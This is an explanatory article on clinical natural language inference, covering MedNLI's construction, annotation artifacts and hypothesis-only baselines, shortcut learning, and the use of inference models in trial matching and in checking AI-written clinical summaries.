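# Clinical natural language inference and shortcut learning in medical language models

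## What is clinical natural language inference, and what is a shortcut?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding what one text, the premise, implies about the truth of another, the hypothesis. A system takes the premise as true and labels the hypothesis *entailment* if it must also be true, *contradiction* if it must be false, and *neutral* if it could be either. Older papers call this task recognizing textual entailment. In clinical NLI, the premise comes from a medical text, such as a sentence in a patient's note or a section of a trial report, and the hypothesis is a statement about the patient or the trial.

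Researchers usually test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of pairs with known labels, and report its accuracy. High accuracy is only limited evidence that the model can work out what a record implies, because the wording of the hypothesis often indicates the label. A model can therefore use a shortcut, a rule that predicts the label from that wording without using the record.

### The three labels in practice

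*Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain* (Romanov and Shivade, 2018) introduced MedNLI, the best-known clinical dataset. Its premises come from intensive care patients' notes, and clinicians wrote the hypotheses. One premise is "ALT, AST, and lactate were elevated as noted above", and its hypothesis is "patient has abnormal lfts". ALT and AST are liver enzymes and "lfts" are liver function tests, so the label is entailment. Another premise describes a patient who grew more breathless in hospital and needed BiPAP (a mask that pushes air in under pressure) and then a non-rebreather mask, which supplies concentrated oxygen. This contradicts the hypothesis "The patient is on room air". A third premise, about a chest X-ray that showed mild congestive heart failure, is neutral towards "The patient complains of cough", because heart failure can cause a cough but this patient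 may not have one.

"Must be true" is looser here than in logic. Clinicians were asked to write statements that were definitely true, might be true or were definitely false, given medical knowledge and common sense. In a pilot, two radiologists disagreed mostly about whether to choose "definitely" or "maybe", because one was thinking of the usual case and the other of an exception.

The contradiction label also depends on a convention. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a boat that sank in the Pacific and a boat that sank in the Atlantic. The two sentences conflict only if they describe the same event. In MedNLI, both sentences concern the same patient, but they can leave the time unspecified. The patient on BiPAP may well have been breathing room air a week later, so the contradiction label assumes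 that both sentences refer to the same time.

### Why clinical text is hard

Clinicians write notes in a hurry for other clinicians and leave out whatever a colleague can fill in. These omissions led to some of the errors that Romanov and Shivade collected from their 2018 neural networks. "No CP or fevers" entails that the patient has no angina if the reader knows that "CP" means chest pain, but the models predicted neutral. "WBC 12, Hct 41" entails a slightly raised white cell count, which a reader can recognize only by knowing the normal range, and the models predicted contradiction. A reader also needs medical knowledge to recognize that an EKG with T-wave depression is not normal, because no word in the premise marks it as abnormal.

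Negation matters more in clinical notes than in most prose, because notes record at length what a patient does not have. The models got up to about 75% of such cases right, but they mislabelled "Head CT was negative for bleed" as neutral towards the claim that the patient had an intracranial hemorrhage.

MedNLI premises also lack context. Each is taken from a longer note without the surrounding lines, and removing names and dates to protect privacy leaves further gaps. For example, the premise "No known sick contacts" does not show whether the patient has travelled recently, but the models labelled the hypothesis "No recent travel" as entailed.

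### Fine-tuning and prompting

Fine-tuning is one of two common ways to get a model to do the task. Developers start with a network that has already learned general patterns from a large body of text. BERT, released by Google in 2018, is the standard example. They then train the network on thousands of labelled pairs. For each pair, the network produces a score for every label, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights so that the correct label scores higher next time. MedNLI has 11,232 pairs for training and another 1,422 for the final test.

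In zero-shot use, a large language model gets an instruction, the premise and the hypothesis, but no labelled pairs. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) end the instruction with "Answer with one word: entailment, neutral, or contradiction". For the models they ran themselves, the prediction was whichever of those words had the highest probability. Few-shot prompting adds a handful of worked examples to the prompt without changing the model's weights. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama and Mistral models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. On most NLI benchmarks, the models' accuracy was poor with no examples and much better with one, and it levelled off after about ten. Current models depend less on examples, and *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical evaluation, tested them on MedNLI with none.

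Fine-tuning exposes a network thousands of times to one dataset's wording patterns, which it can learn as shortcuts. Zero-shot use avoids that exposure, but the model may have learned similar associations from its general training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found signs that large language models still benefit from such cues.

### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real use. Its toy example is a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always sit at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network learns to classify the shapes by their position. It does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance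 once the shapes move elsewhere.

At least three rules fit those training pictures: shape, position, and number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Nothing in the pictures or their labels favours shape over the other rules, although people assume shape is the intended one.

The same paper describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could then predict pneumonia reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

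In NLI, a model is meant to compare the hypothesis with the premise. A rule such as "if the hypothesis contains *no*, answer contradiction" skips this comparison but still raises accuracy on some benchmarks.

Overfitting, contamination and lack of knowledge can also cause misleading or disappointing scores. An overfitted model has learned details peculiar to its training items, so it fails on new items from the same source, where a shortcut would still work. Contamination means that the benchmark's own items were in the model's training data, so the model may be reproducing a remembered answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis use newly written items to separate memory from shortcuts. A model can't have memorized a sentence pair that didn't exist when it was trained, but a shortcut will still work if the new pairs are written in the old style. A model can also simply lack medical knowledge. If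 it hasn't learned that AST is linked to the liver, it has no sound way to reach the "abnormal lfts" label.

The table sets out the accuracy to expect from each fault on its own.

| Fault | Test items from the same benchmark | Newly written items in the same style | Items where the cue points the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Low | Low | Low |
| Contamination | High | Lower | Lower |
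| Shortcut | High | High | Low |
| Lack of knowledge | Low where the item needs the missing fact | Same | Same |

Real models have a mix of these faults, and one can hide another. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, found that MedNLI hypotheses that call something normal tend to be contradictions. A model that cannot interpret a creatinine value could therefore still label a "normal creatinine" hypothesis correctly much of the time, so its score would not reveal the gap.

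### Why an ordinary test set misses it

The usual safeguard in machine learning is a held-out test set. Developers split their data at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the rest. This catches overfitting but not shortcuts, because a random split leaves the same accidental patterns in both parts.

A simple ratio makes the point. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, look for giveaway words by computing, for each word *w* and label *l*,

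p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w),

which is the share of hypotheses containing *w* that carry label *l*. Suppose that nine in ten training hypotheses with the word "nobody" are contradictions. The same people wrote the test hypotheses, under the same instructions, so about nine in ten of the test hypotheses with "nobody" will be contradictions too. The rule "nobody means contradiction" then scores about 90% on them without any use of a premise.

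Collecting more data in the same way does not solve this, because the new data will have the same bias. Further training does not help either, because while a simple rule keeps producing correct labels, the model has little error left to correct. An out-of-distribution test, which differs from the training data in a systematic way, exposes the shortcut. For the stars and moons, that means moving them to new positions. For NLI, it could mean using a "nobody" hypothesis that the premise entails.

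### How the problem came to light, 2015–2019

The findings that made shortcuts a standard worry in NLI are old and come from data in everyday English. They still matter here because MedNLI was created with a method copied from that earlier work.

That method comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman and colleagues released in 2015. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, read photo captions without seeing the photos. For each one, they wrote a new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. SNLI has 570,152 pairs, roughly a hundred times more than any earlier resource of the kind, and enough to train neural networks. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) then introduced MultiNLI, which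 has 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English.

People who have to write a false sentence quickly often add a "not". *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) showed how regular such habits were. The words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were signs of contradiction. Neutral hypotheses tended to add a purpose or a cause; for example, a woman selling bamboo sticks became a woman selling them to provide for her family. Entailed hypotheses tended to replace specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal" and "beach" with "outdoors". The workers' instructions included the sample answer "There are animals outdoors", which probably gave them the idea. These patterns are still called annotation artifacts, the paper's term for them.

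To test how well the artifacts predicted the labels, Gururangan and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only baseline, a classifier that sees the hypotheses and labels without the premises. If predicting the label required both texts, this classifier should do no better than always guessing the most common label. They used fastText, a simple program that works from single words and word pairs. It reached 67.0% on SNLI, compared with 34.3% for guessing the most common label, and 53.9% on MultiNLI, compared with 35.4%.

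Poliak and colleagues independently ran the same check with a neural network. It scored 69.0% on SNLI, and it beat always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. They note that a hypothesis-only model may be using true background knowledge about the world, which is at least part of understanding language, or may merely be exploiting accidents of the dataset. This distinction matters in medicine, and the score alone is not enough to make it.

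Gururangan and colleagues also split the test items into easy ones, which the premise-blind classifier had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The strongest of the three full models they tested scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap suggests this, but 72.7% is still far above chance, and items without a giveaway word may be harder for other reasons.

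A hypothesis-only baseline cannot detect a cue that depends on both texts. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested whether models relied on one such cue, the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words. In the MultiNLI training set, 2,158 examples support this rule and 261 contradict it. It fails, for example, on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". The researchers generated 30,000 pairs from templates, half consistent with this rule or two narrower versions of it and half not, and tested four models that had scored well on MultiNLI. The models were almost always right when the rule gave the right answer. When it gave the wrong one, their accuracy was mostly under 10%, while chance was 50%. BERT, which had the highest MultiNLI score of the four, scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject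 and object. Adding pairs of this type to the training data made the failures less severe, so the original MultiNLI examples were partly responsible.

A model trained on such data may still use the premise. To test this, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took 300 SNLI items that a simple model had labelled correctly, probably because of artifacts. They rewrote each premise so that a different label became correct, without changing the hypothesis. A model that used only the hypothesis would repeat its old answer and be wrong. The fine-tuned model they tested, RoBERTa, was right on 76% to 90% of the items for five of the six possible label changes, and on 42% for the change from neutral to entailment. A high hypothesis-only score is therefore a warning about the dataset, but it doesn't prove that a particular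 model ignores the premise. A later, broader study, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that models given both texts may still rely on such cues, depending on the task and data.

Developers of large language models now seldom report results on SNLI and MultiNLI, but researchers still use the baseline. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) describes a new Hebrew benchmark and runs the baseline as a routine check on its data. The check is still needed when language models write the hypotheses instead of people. In the model-written hypotheses in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), the capitalized word "There" indicated entailment, possibly because the models had copied it from an example in their prompt.

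## What is clinical inference used for in decision support and predictive models?

Entailment labels are mainly useful to clinicians when they help with a decision, such as whether to offer a patient a place in a trial or whether an AI-written discharge summary is fit to sign. Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice for such decisions, and much of it depends on judging whether a record supports a statement. The table lists five uses and the harm that each kind of error can do.

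| Use | Premise | Hypothesis | Harm from a false "entailed" | Harm from a false "contradicted" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching patients to trials | The patient's notes | The patient meets this inclusion criterion | Staff put forward an unsuitable patient, who may get an unsafe treatment | An eligible patient never hears of the trial |
| Checking care against a guideline | The patient's notes | The patient received the recommended care | Nobody notices that the patient missed a treatment | Clinicians get a false alarm, and the patient may get a treatment twice |
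| Checking AI-written text | The patient's record | One sentence of the summary or report | The next clinician acts on a false statement | A clinician wastes time or deletes a true statement that the patient's next doctor needs |
| Extracting variables for a predictive model | The patient's notes | The patient currently smokes | The model overstates the patient's risk | The model understates the patient's risk |
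| Comparing trial evidence | One trial's results | A claim about the treatment | Reviewers miss a conflict, and patients may get a treatment that does not work | Reviewers see a conflict that does not exist, and patients may miss a useful treatment |

The harms in the first row are reversed for an exclusion criterion, such as a recent heart attack, because a patient who meets it cannot join the trial.

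### Matching patients to trials

*Matching Patients to Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes TrialGPT, which finds trials for a patient in three steps. First, a language model reads a short description of the patient and writes up to 32 search terms, which are used to narrow tens of thousands of trials to a few hundred. For each criterion in these trials, GPT-4 then explains how the criterion relates to the patient, lists the relevant sentences in the description and chooses a label. Finally, the system combines the labels into a score for each trial and ranks the trials.

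The second step is close to NLI. For an inclusion criterion, entailment means "included", contradiction means "not included" and neutral means "not enough information". Jin and colleagues used this mapping for the older models they compared with TrialGPT, but they gave GPT-4 its own set of labels because exclusion criteria are worded inconsistently. For example, "Pregnancy" and "The patient should not be pregnant" both exclude pregnant women from a trial, but a pregnant woman's notes entail the first and contradict the second.

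Three physicians checked 1,015 of TrialGPT's judgments, and 87.3% of the labels were right. The physicians' own accuracy was 88.7% to 90.0%, measured against a consensus they had helped form. They rated 26 of TrialGPT's judgments plainly incorrect. In eight of these, it answered "not enough information" when the description implied the answer, and in four it lacked medical knowledge, such as the fact that two terms mean the same thing.

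The older models included several that developers had fine-tuned on MedNLI. The best of them scored 0.62 at identifying trials that the patient should not enter, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. TrialGPT scored 0.80. Training on MedNLI's short pairs was therefore poor preparation for this task, but GPT-4 is also far larger than the older models, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from MedNLI.

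All of these patients were short written cases, but Syed, Hamidi and colleagues (2026), in *Translating evidence into practice*, adapted TrialGPT to read real progress notes at a Texas health center, using a small open model on the center's own machines. They screened 149 patients for one trial, and the system was right about 96.7% of them. Sensitivity, the share of eligible patients found, is more informative here than accuracy, because only 11 patients were eligible and rejecting everybody would have been right 92.6% of the time. The system found 9 of the 11 (82%), while a human screener found 4. With so few eligible patients, the 95% confidence interval for the system's sensitivity runs from 52% to 95%. A meta-analysis, *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention*, reports a similar gap between accuracy and sensitivity, with pooled values of 93% and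 80%.

The Texas system also recommended three patients who were not eligible. Two had Lewy body disease, which the system misclassified as Alzheimer's-related psychosis. The third had recently had a cardiac flare-up, and the trial's safety rules excluded such patients. A coordinator who accepted that recommendation without checking could have exposed the patient to the danger the rule was meant to prevent.

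Stronger evidence of benefit comes from a randomized trial of RECTIFIER, a language model tool at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. According to HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination*, researchers randomly assigned 4,476 patients to manual or AI-assisted screening for a heart failure trial. With the tool, staff determined eligibility at about 1.8 times the manual rate and found 20.4% of patients eligible, compared with 12.7% by hand. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups of patients differed. Three of the researchers hold equity in the company AIwithCare, according to the hospital system's press release, *AI screening for clinical trial speeds up enrollment*.

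TrialGPT 2.0, the successor to TrialGPT, considers more than eligibility. In *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested it on 27 live cases at a tumor board, a meeting where specialists discuss cancer patients. The system and the board's staff searched for trials separately, and the board then chose from both lists. It chose 54 trials, of which 37 were found only by TrialGPT 2.0, 9 only by the staff and 8 by both. In 10 cases, the board chose trials found by TrialGPT 2.0 but none found by the staff. The study did not track whether the patients enrolled.

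The clinicians judged 282 of the system's 339 suggestions eligible but not worth recommending, often because a standard treatment suited the patient better. In three other cases, the board chose only trials that the staff had found, because TrialGPT 2.0 had read the criteria too literally. It excluded one patient from a trial for previously untreated people because the record showed chemotherapy. The clinicians realized that doctors had given the chemotherapy after mistaking the lung tumor for the spread of another cancer, so the lung tumor was effectively untreated. The notes entailed that the patient had received chemotherapy, but the criterion was meant to establish whether the lung tumor had been treated.

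Fang and colleagues also timed two clinicians as they judged the suitability of nine trials for each of 100 patients. The system cut the average time from 130 to 58 seconds per patient, excluding time spent reading the patient's history. Agreement with the consensus labels was about the same with the system (94.0%) as without it (94.2%), but the clinicians recommended a clearly unsuitable trial once with the system and 14 times without it. The consensus drew on these clinicians' own labels, which probably inflated both agreement figures.

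### How errors compound

A trial's verdict depends on many judgments at once. *A Survey on LLM-Assisted Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2025) gives a strict rule for combining them: one met exclusion criterion or one unmet inclusion criterion is enough to rule a patient out. Suppose that a trial has 20 criteria and that software judges each correctly with probability *p*. If its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 20 right is *p*²⁰:

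0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 and 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

At 95% accuracy, the software would accept only 36% of truly eligible patients, because a single error is enough to reject one. But the strict rule would also protect patients from unsuitable trials by rarely letting an ineligible one through. Someone who fails exactly one criterion gets in only if the software errs on that criterion and is right about the other 19, which happens about 2% of the time (0.05 × 0.95¹⁹).

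Twenty eligibility criteria is a realistic number for a clinical trial. In *Real-world validation of a multimodal LLM-powered pipeline*, Callies, Bodinier and colleagues (2025) tested software from the company Inato on 36 trials with 650 criteria in total, or about 18 each. The software judged 93% of criteria correctly on a public benchmark and 87% in use at 30 research sites. If errors were independent, 87% accuracy would mean that only 6% of patients had all 20 criteria judged correctly. The researchers tried several rules based on the number or percentage of failed criteria, but none gave an acceptable balance between missing eligible patients and accepting unsuitable ones.

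The 87% may understate the software's accuracy. The answers it was scored against came from staff who used it, and where staff had only accepted or rejected a patient as a whole, the researchers inferred some of the answers for individual criteria. In more than 80% of the apparent errors, the software had ruled a patient out. Callies and colleagues suggest that staff were reluctant to exclude anyone without looking further.

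*A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (2025) notes that requiring a match on every trial criterion often excludes patients who may still be eligible, and it cites a study in which giving more weight to important criteria improved the results. The weights should be set so that many minor matches cannot outweigh a safety exclusion.

### Why errors are not independent

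One missing page or misread date can cause several errors for the same patient, while a vague criterion can cause errors for many patients. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish between these patterns. With 20 criteria and 95% average accuracy, software could make all its errors on the same 5% of patients and judge everyone else correctly. It could also get one criterion wrong for every patient, and would then reject every eligible patient.

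A shortcut can concentrate errors on one criterion because its wording is the same for every patient. A model that had learned MedNLI's link between "normal" and contradiction might reject many patients on a criterion such as "normal kidney function", whatever their test results. Checking again with the same model would not correct these errors.

A different model may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

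*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found the same problem in a panel of nine models that judged about 1,000 items. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. About half of these shared mistakes were false predictions of "contradiction", although only 16.5% of the items had that label. This fits a shared shortcut but does not prove one, since some of the items may have been mislabeled.

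### Checking AI-written summaries and reports

Shared errors matter especially when one language model checks another's writing. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks a summary of a hospital stay against the patient's record. It splits the summary into single statements and searches the record for up to 50 facts relevant to each one. A language model then labels each statement "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed". In one example, a summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason for putting a patient on a breathing tube, but the nursing notes gave a procedure, so the model labeled the statement "not supported".

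To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays, with three clinicians labelling each statement. On full sentences from AI-written summaries, VeriFact's labels matched the clinicians' consensus 92.7% of the time, while individual clinicians agreed with each other 84.7% of the time. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. However, the two figures are not directly comparable, because a majority vote removes some individual mistakes and is therefore easier to agree with than a single clinician.

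The high figure also depends on the easy label, "supported". Most statements in the AI-written summaries were supported, and clinicians usually agreed about those. Where at least one clinician had chosen "not supported", agreement fell to between 31% and 34%, hardly better than chance. One of the best versions of VeriFact never used the label "not addressed" on sentences from AI-written summaries. The purpose of a checker is to catch unsupported statements, but the test has no reliable standard for those and doesn't provide good evidence that VeriFact can identify them.

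VeriFact has two other weaknesses. The same model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the summaries, split them into statements and judged them, so a misreading that produced a false sentence could also lead the model to approve it. VeriFact also checks only the statements in a summary, so it cannot detect omissions.

A statement without support in the notes may still be true. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) split physicians' discharge summaries for 200 hospital stays into 33,522 facts and looked for each one in the patient's earlier notes. They found support for only 18.8%, compared with about 65% of the facts in AI-written summaries. Physicians also write down what they learned at the bedside and their plans for the weeks ahead. A checker that treated every unsupported statement as false would flag about four out of five facts that physicians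 wrote.

A language model produced the 18.8% estimate, using a strict standard that required direct support in the notes. The records were also incomplete, because both this study and the VeriFact test used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. Chung and colleagues point out that it lacks notes from other hospital wards.

Checkers also define their labels differently. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) includes a prompt for labelling whether a reference summary supports a claim, contradicts it or does not address it. These labels resemble the three NLI labels, except that a change in certainty counts as a contradiction. If the reference mentions possible pneumonia and the claim is that the patient has pneumonia, the label is "contradicted", whereas the usual NLI label would be neutral. *CARE* (2026), which covers summaries of chest X-ray findings, groups contradictions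 and invented diagnoses under "unsupported". Accuracy figures for two checkers may therefore measure performance on different tasks.

In radiology, a single word can reverse a finding. *RadSEM* (2026) gives the example of "no effusion" and "effusion" (a build-up of fluid), which a measure based on shared words would score as similar. Its method compares reports finding by finding and gives no credit for such a pair. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) also splits a generated report into single findings, and its model gives the probability that a physician's report supports, contradicts or does not address each one. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) applies the same kind of check within one report, with the findings section as the premise and the conclusion as the hypothesis. It uses a model to look for errors such as the wrong side of the body or "normal" in place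 of cancer.

### Guidelines, predictive models and conflicting trials

Checking care against a guideline takes several judgments. If a guideline recommends a blood thinner for certain patients with an irregular heartbeat, software must establish that the patient has the condition, that nobody has prescribed the drug, and that the notes record no good reason for leaving it out, such as a recent bleed. If the notes don't mention a prescription, the patient may never have got the drug, or another clinic may have prescribed it. Software that treats "neutral" as "contradicted" will raise false alarms about patients whose care is split between providers.

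Predictive models often need the same facts as variables. A developer might turn "quit smoking in 2019" into "current smoker: no", and a model would then use that value with others to estimate the patient's risk. When the notes do not mention smoking, the safe value is "unknown", but many datasets have only yes and no. Errors at this stage can also spread further than the patient concerned. If they get into the training data, they affect the risk estimates for everyone the model later scores. (Models that predict directly from notes have faults of their own, which a later section covers.)

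*PRomop* (2026) describes a system that prepares one structured record for each patient. Its tools for trial matching, standard-of-care checks and population analysis all read from that record. Staff need to correct a mistake only once, but until they do, a wrong entry about smoking or an earlier treatment reaches all three tools.

Researchers who compare trials use inference to find claims that conflict. NLI4CT, a dataset of statements about breast cancer trial reports, tests part of this skill. Conflict between trials is looser than contradiction in NLI, because contradiction assumes that both sentences describe the same event. "The drug reduced deaths" in one trial and "the drug did not reduce deaths" in another can both be true if the patients, doses or length of follow-up differed. They conflict only as evidence about a general claim about the drug, so software has to identify that claim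 before it can compare them.

### Does inference still need its own component?

Current systems increasingly skip the separate inference step. One matcher in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) puts the patient's chart and a trial's full listing in one prompt to a language model, which returns a yes or no with a short reason. TrialGPT 2.0 also makes one assessment per trial, whereas the original TrialGPT labelled every criterion. On public benchmarks, it ranked trials better than the original and ran about three times as fast, though the two versions also differ in other ways. Most of the trials that the tumor board's clinicians turned down were ones the patient was eligible for, which also supports this approach.

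These systems still perform the same inference. For each trial, TrialGPT 2.0 lists reasons the patient qualifies, reasons the patient does not, and missing information, which correspond closely to entailment, contradiction and neutral. *SatIR* (2026) uses formal logic to search for trials but leaves the final match to a language model that reads the original text, because some criteria are too hard to formalize. A model that writes a discharge summary must also avoid sentences that the notes do not support, and a checker like VeriFact then explicitly tests each statement for that support.

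Small, separate models trained on MedNLI excluded trials poorly in the TrialGPT comparison, which is a strong reason not to use them, but there is less reason to drop criterion-level labels altogether. Experts can check those labels one at a time, as the three physicians did for TrialGPT, and find the criteria on which a system keeps failing, which a single yes or no for the whole trial would hide. In *TrialMatchAI* (2025), experts reviewed 950 criterion-level judgments and found that the system recognized 96.9% of the exclusion criteria that a patient did not meet, but only 89.7% of those that the patient did meet. Errors of the second kind could put an unsuitable patient into a trial.

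## How much of MedNLI can be answered without reading the patient's record?

Herlihy and Rudinger's 2021 study of MedNLI's artifacts found that a simple program that reads only the hypotheses labels 62.6% of the test items correctly, compared with 33.3% for blind guessing. A program would get the same score by answering 44% of the items correctly and guessing at random on the rest, because 0.44 + 0.56/3 ≈ 0.626. The way clinicians wrote the hypotheses explains much of this result.

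### How clinicians wrote the sentences

Romanov and Shivade took their premises from MIMIC-III, which held the records of 38,597 patients and about 2.08 million notes. To limit the risk to privacy, they used notes from patients who had died, according to the dataset's official page, *MedNLI* (Shivade, 2019). Clinicians on the team recommended the Past Medical History section as the most informative part of a note. The researchers used a short program to find that section by its capitalized heading and another to split it into sentences, then drew sentences at random.

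For each premise, the clinicians wrote one true, one possible and one false sentence. For the premise "Patient has type II diabetes", the instructions gave "Patient suffers from a chronic condition" as an example of a true sentence, "Patient has hypertension" as a possible one, and "The patient's insulin levels are normal without any medications" as a false one.

Two radiologists tried the task first, with 100 premises each. They discarded 16 premises that supported no useful inference, often because the removal of names and dates had left too little behind. The other 184 produced 552 pairs. Each radiologist then labelled the pairs that the other had written, and Romanov and Shivade measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

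κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Kappa was 0.78. With three equally common labels, p_e is about one third, so the radiologists agreed on roughly 85% of the pairs.

Two medical residents then joined them, and the four clinicians wrote sentences for 4,683 premises in six weeks. This produced 14,049 pairs, or about 3,500 per person if they shared the work equally. Romanov and Shivade lacked the time and money to have a second clinician label the final pairs, so each label records what the writer intended. The pilot suggests that a colleague would have chosen a different label for about one pair in seven.

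Every premise has one hypothesis of each kind, so the labels are exactly balanced. Romanov and Shivade put each premise in only one of the training, development and test sets, which stops a model from recognizing a test premise from training. They don't describe separating the writers in this way, so one writer's habits can appear in all three sets.

### What a premise-blind classifier gets right

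Romanov and Shivade checked MedNLI for the artifacts known from everyday-English datasets. They ran the hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues, which scored 61.9%. Their four baseline models, which saw both the premise and the hypothesis, scored between 51.9% and 73.5%. Adapting the best of them to the vocabulary of clinical notes raised its score to about 77%.

The 51.9% came from a system with 35 hand-designed features, most of which measured how similar the premise and hypothesis were in wording or medical meaning. It had features for negation but none for other individual words, so it could not learn that "normal" tends to mean contradiction. Although the system compared the two texts, it scored ten points lower than a classifier given only the hypothesis.

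Romanov and Shivade also trained neural networks on everyday English, using SNLI or one genre of MultiNLI, and tested them on MedNLI without further training. These networks scored between 44% and 52%. They had learned the general task from far larger datasets and were given the premises, but they had no chance to learn how MedNLI's hypotheses were worded. Their training data also contained little medical vocabulary, which must account for some of the gap.

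Herlihy and Rudinger repeated the check with fastText, the simple program that Gururangan and colleagues had used. They trained it on the hypotheses in lower case, with single words and word pairs as features. It scored 64.8% on the development set and 62.6% on the test set. The table shows its answers for the 1,422 test items.

| Correct label | Answered entailment | Answered neutral | Answered contradiction | Share correct |
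|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 255 | 151 | 68 | 53.8% |
| Neutral | 126 | 290 | 58 | 61.2% |
| Contradiction | 69 | 60 | 345 | 72.8% |

Contradictions were the easiest to spot. If the only question were whether a hypothesis contradicts its premise, the same answers would be right 82% of the time, compared with 67% for always answering no.

More than half of fastText's errors (277 of 532) confuse entailment with neutral. The two radiologists also disagreed mostly about these two labels, and Romanov and Shivade's models mostly confused them too, even when given the premise. Some of fastText's errors are therefore on items whose labels are open to dispute.

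The 62.6% is a lower limit on how much of MedNLI can be answered from the hypotheses alone, because a stronger model can find more cues. Without the premises, fastText scored 67.0% on SNLI, and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) reports 72.0% for RoBERTa.

### Which words give the label away

To find the giveaway words, Herlihy and Rudinger computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label. PMI compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

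PMI(word, label) = log₂ [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ].

A PMI of 0 means the word has no connection with the label, and a positive PMI means the word appears with it more often than chance would predict. Suppose a word appears in 30 training hypotheses, 27 of them contradictions and 3 entailments. Contradictions make up 27/30 = 0.9 of the word's appearances and a third of all hypotheses, so its PMI with contradiction is log₂(0.9 × 3) = log₂ 2.7 ≈ 1.43. With three equally common labels, the highest possible PMI is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58.

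Rare words can reach that maximum by chance. If a word occurs five times and is unrelated to the labels, there is a 1 in 81 chance that all five hypotheses have the same label, and a dataset with thousands of words will contain many such coincidences. Herlihy and Rudinger dropped words with fewer than five occurrences and smoothed the remaining counts by adding 50 to each. In the example, the counts of 27, 3 and 0 become 77, 53 and 50, and the PMI falls to log₂(77/180 × 3) ≈ 0.36. The PMI of a word with counts of 5, 0 and 0 falls further, from 1.58 to 0.09, so it ranks below the more common word.

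They also joined the words in each medical phrase, so that "normal creatinine" counted as a single word. Eight of the 15 words with the highest PMI for contradiction begin with "normal", including normal vision, normal heart rhythm and normal blood sugars. Three more begin with "no", such as "no history of falls". One MedNLI premise describes an aorta as mildly tortuous and calcified, and the hypothesis that contradicts it is "the aorta is normal".

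Neutral hypotheses often mention smoking, obesity, joint pain, a head injury or twins. These are common in the general population, and a sentence about something else in the patient's history rarely shows whether they apply.

The words for entailment are less distinctive. Some are general terms, such as "comorbidities" and "steroid medication". Others are qualifiers, such as "possible", "frequent" and "high risk", which probably helped the writers because a qualified statement is easier to make definitely true. "History of cancer" is on the entailment list, while "no history of cancer" and "cancer history" are on the contradiction list. The software presumably joined "cancer history" into a phrase without the "no" that came before it.

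No single entry on these lists can explain much of the score. The most frequent, "smoking", appears in 0.42% of the neutral training hypotheses, or about 16 of 3,744. The classifier did well by adding up many small cues. It also used unjoined text, where "normal" is one fairly common word instead of eight rare phrases. Hypothesis length did not help, because the median was five words for every label, whereas in SNLI neutral hypotheses tended to be longer and entailed ones shorter.

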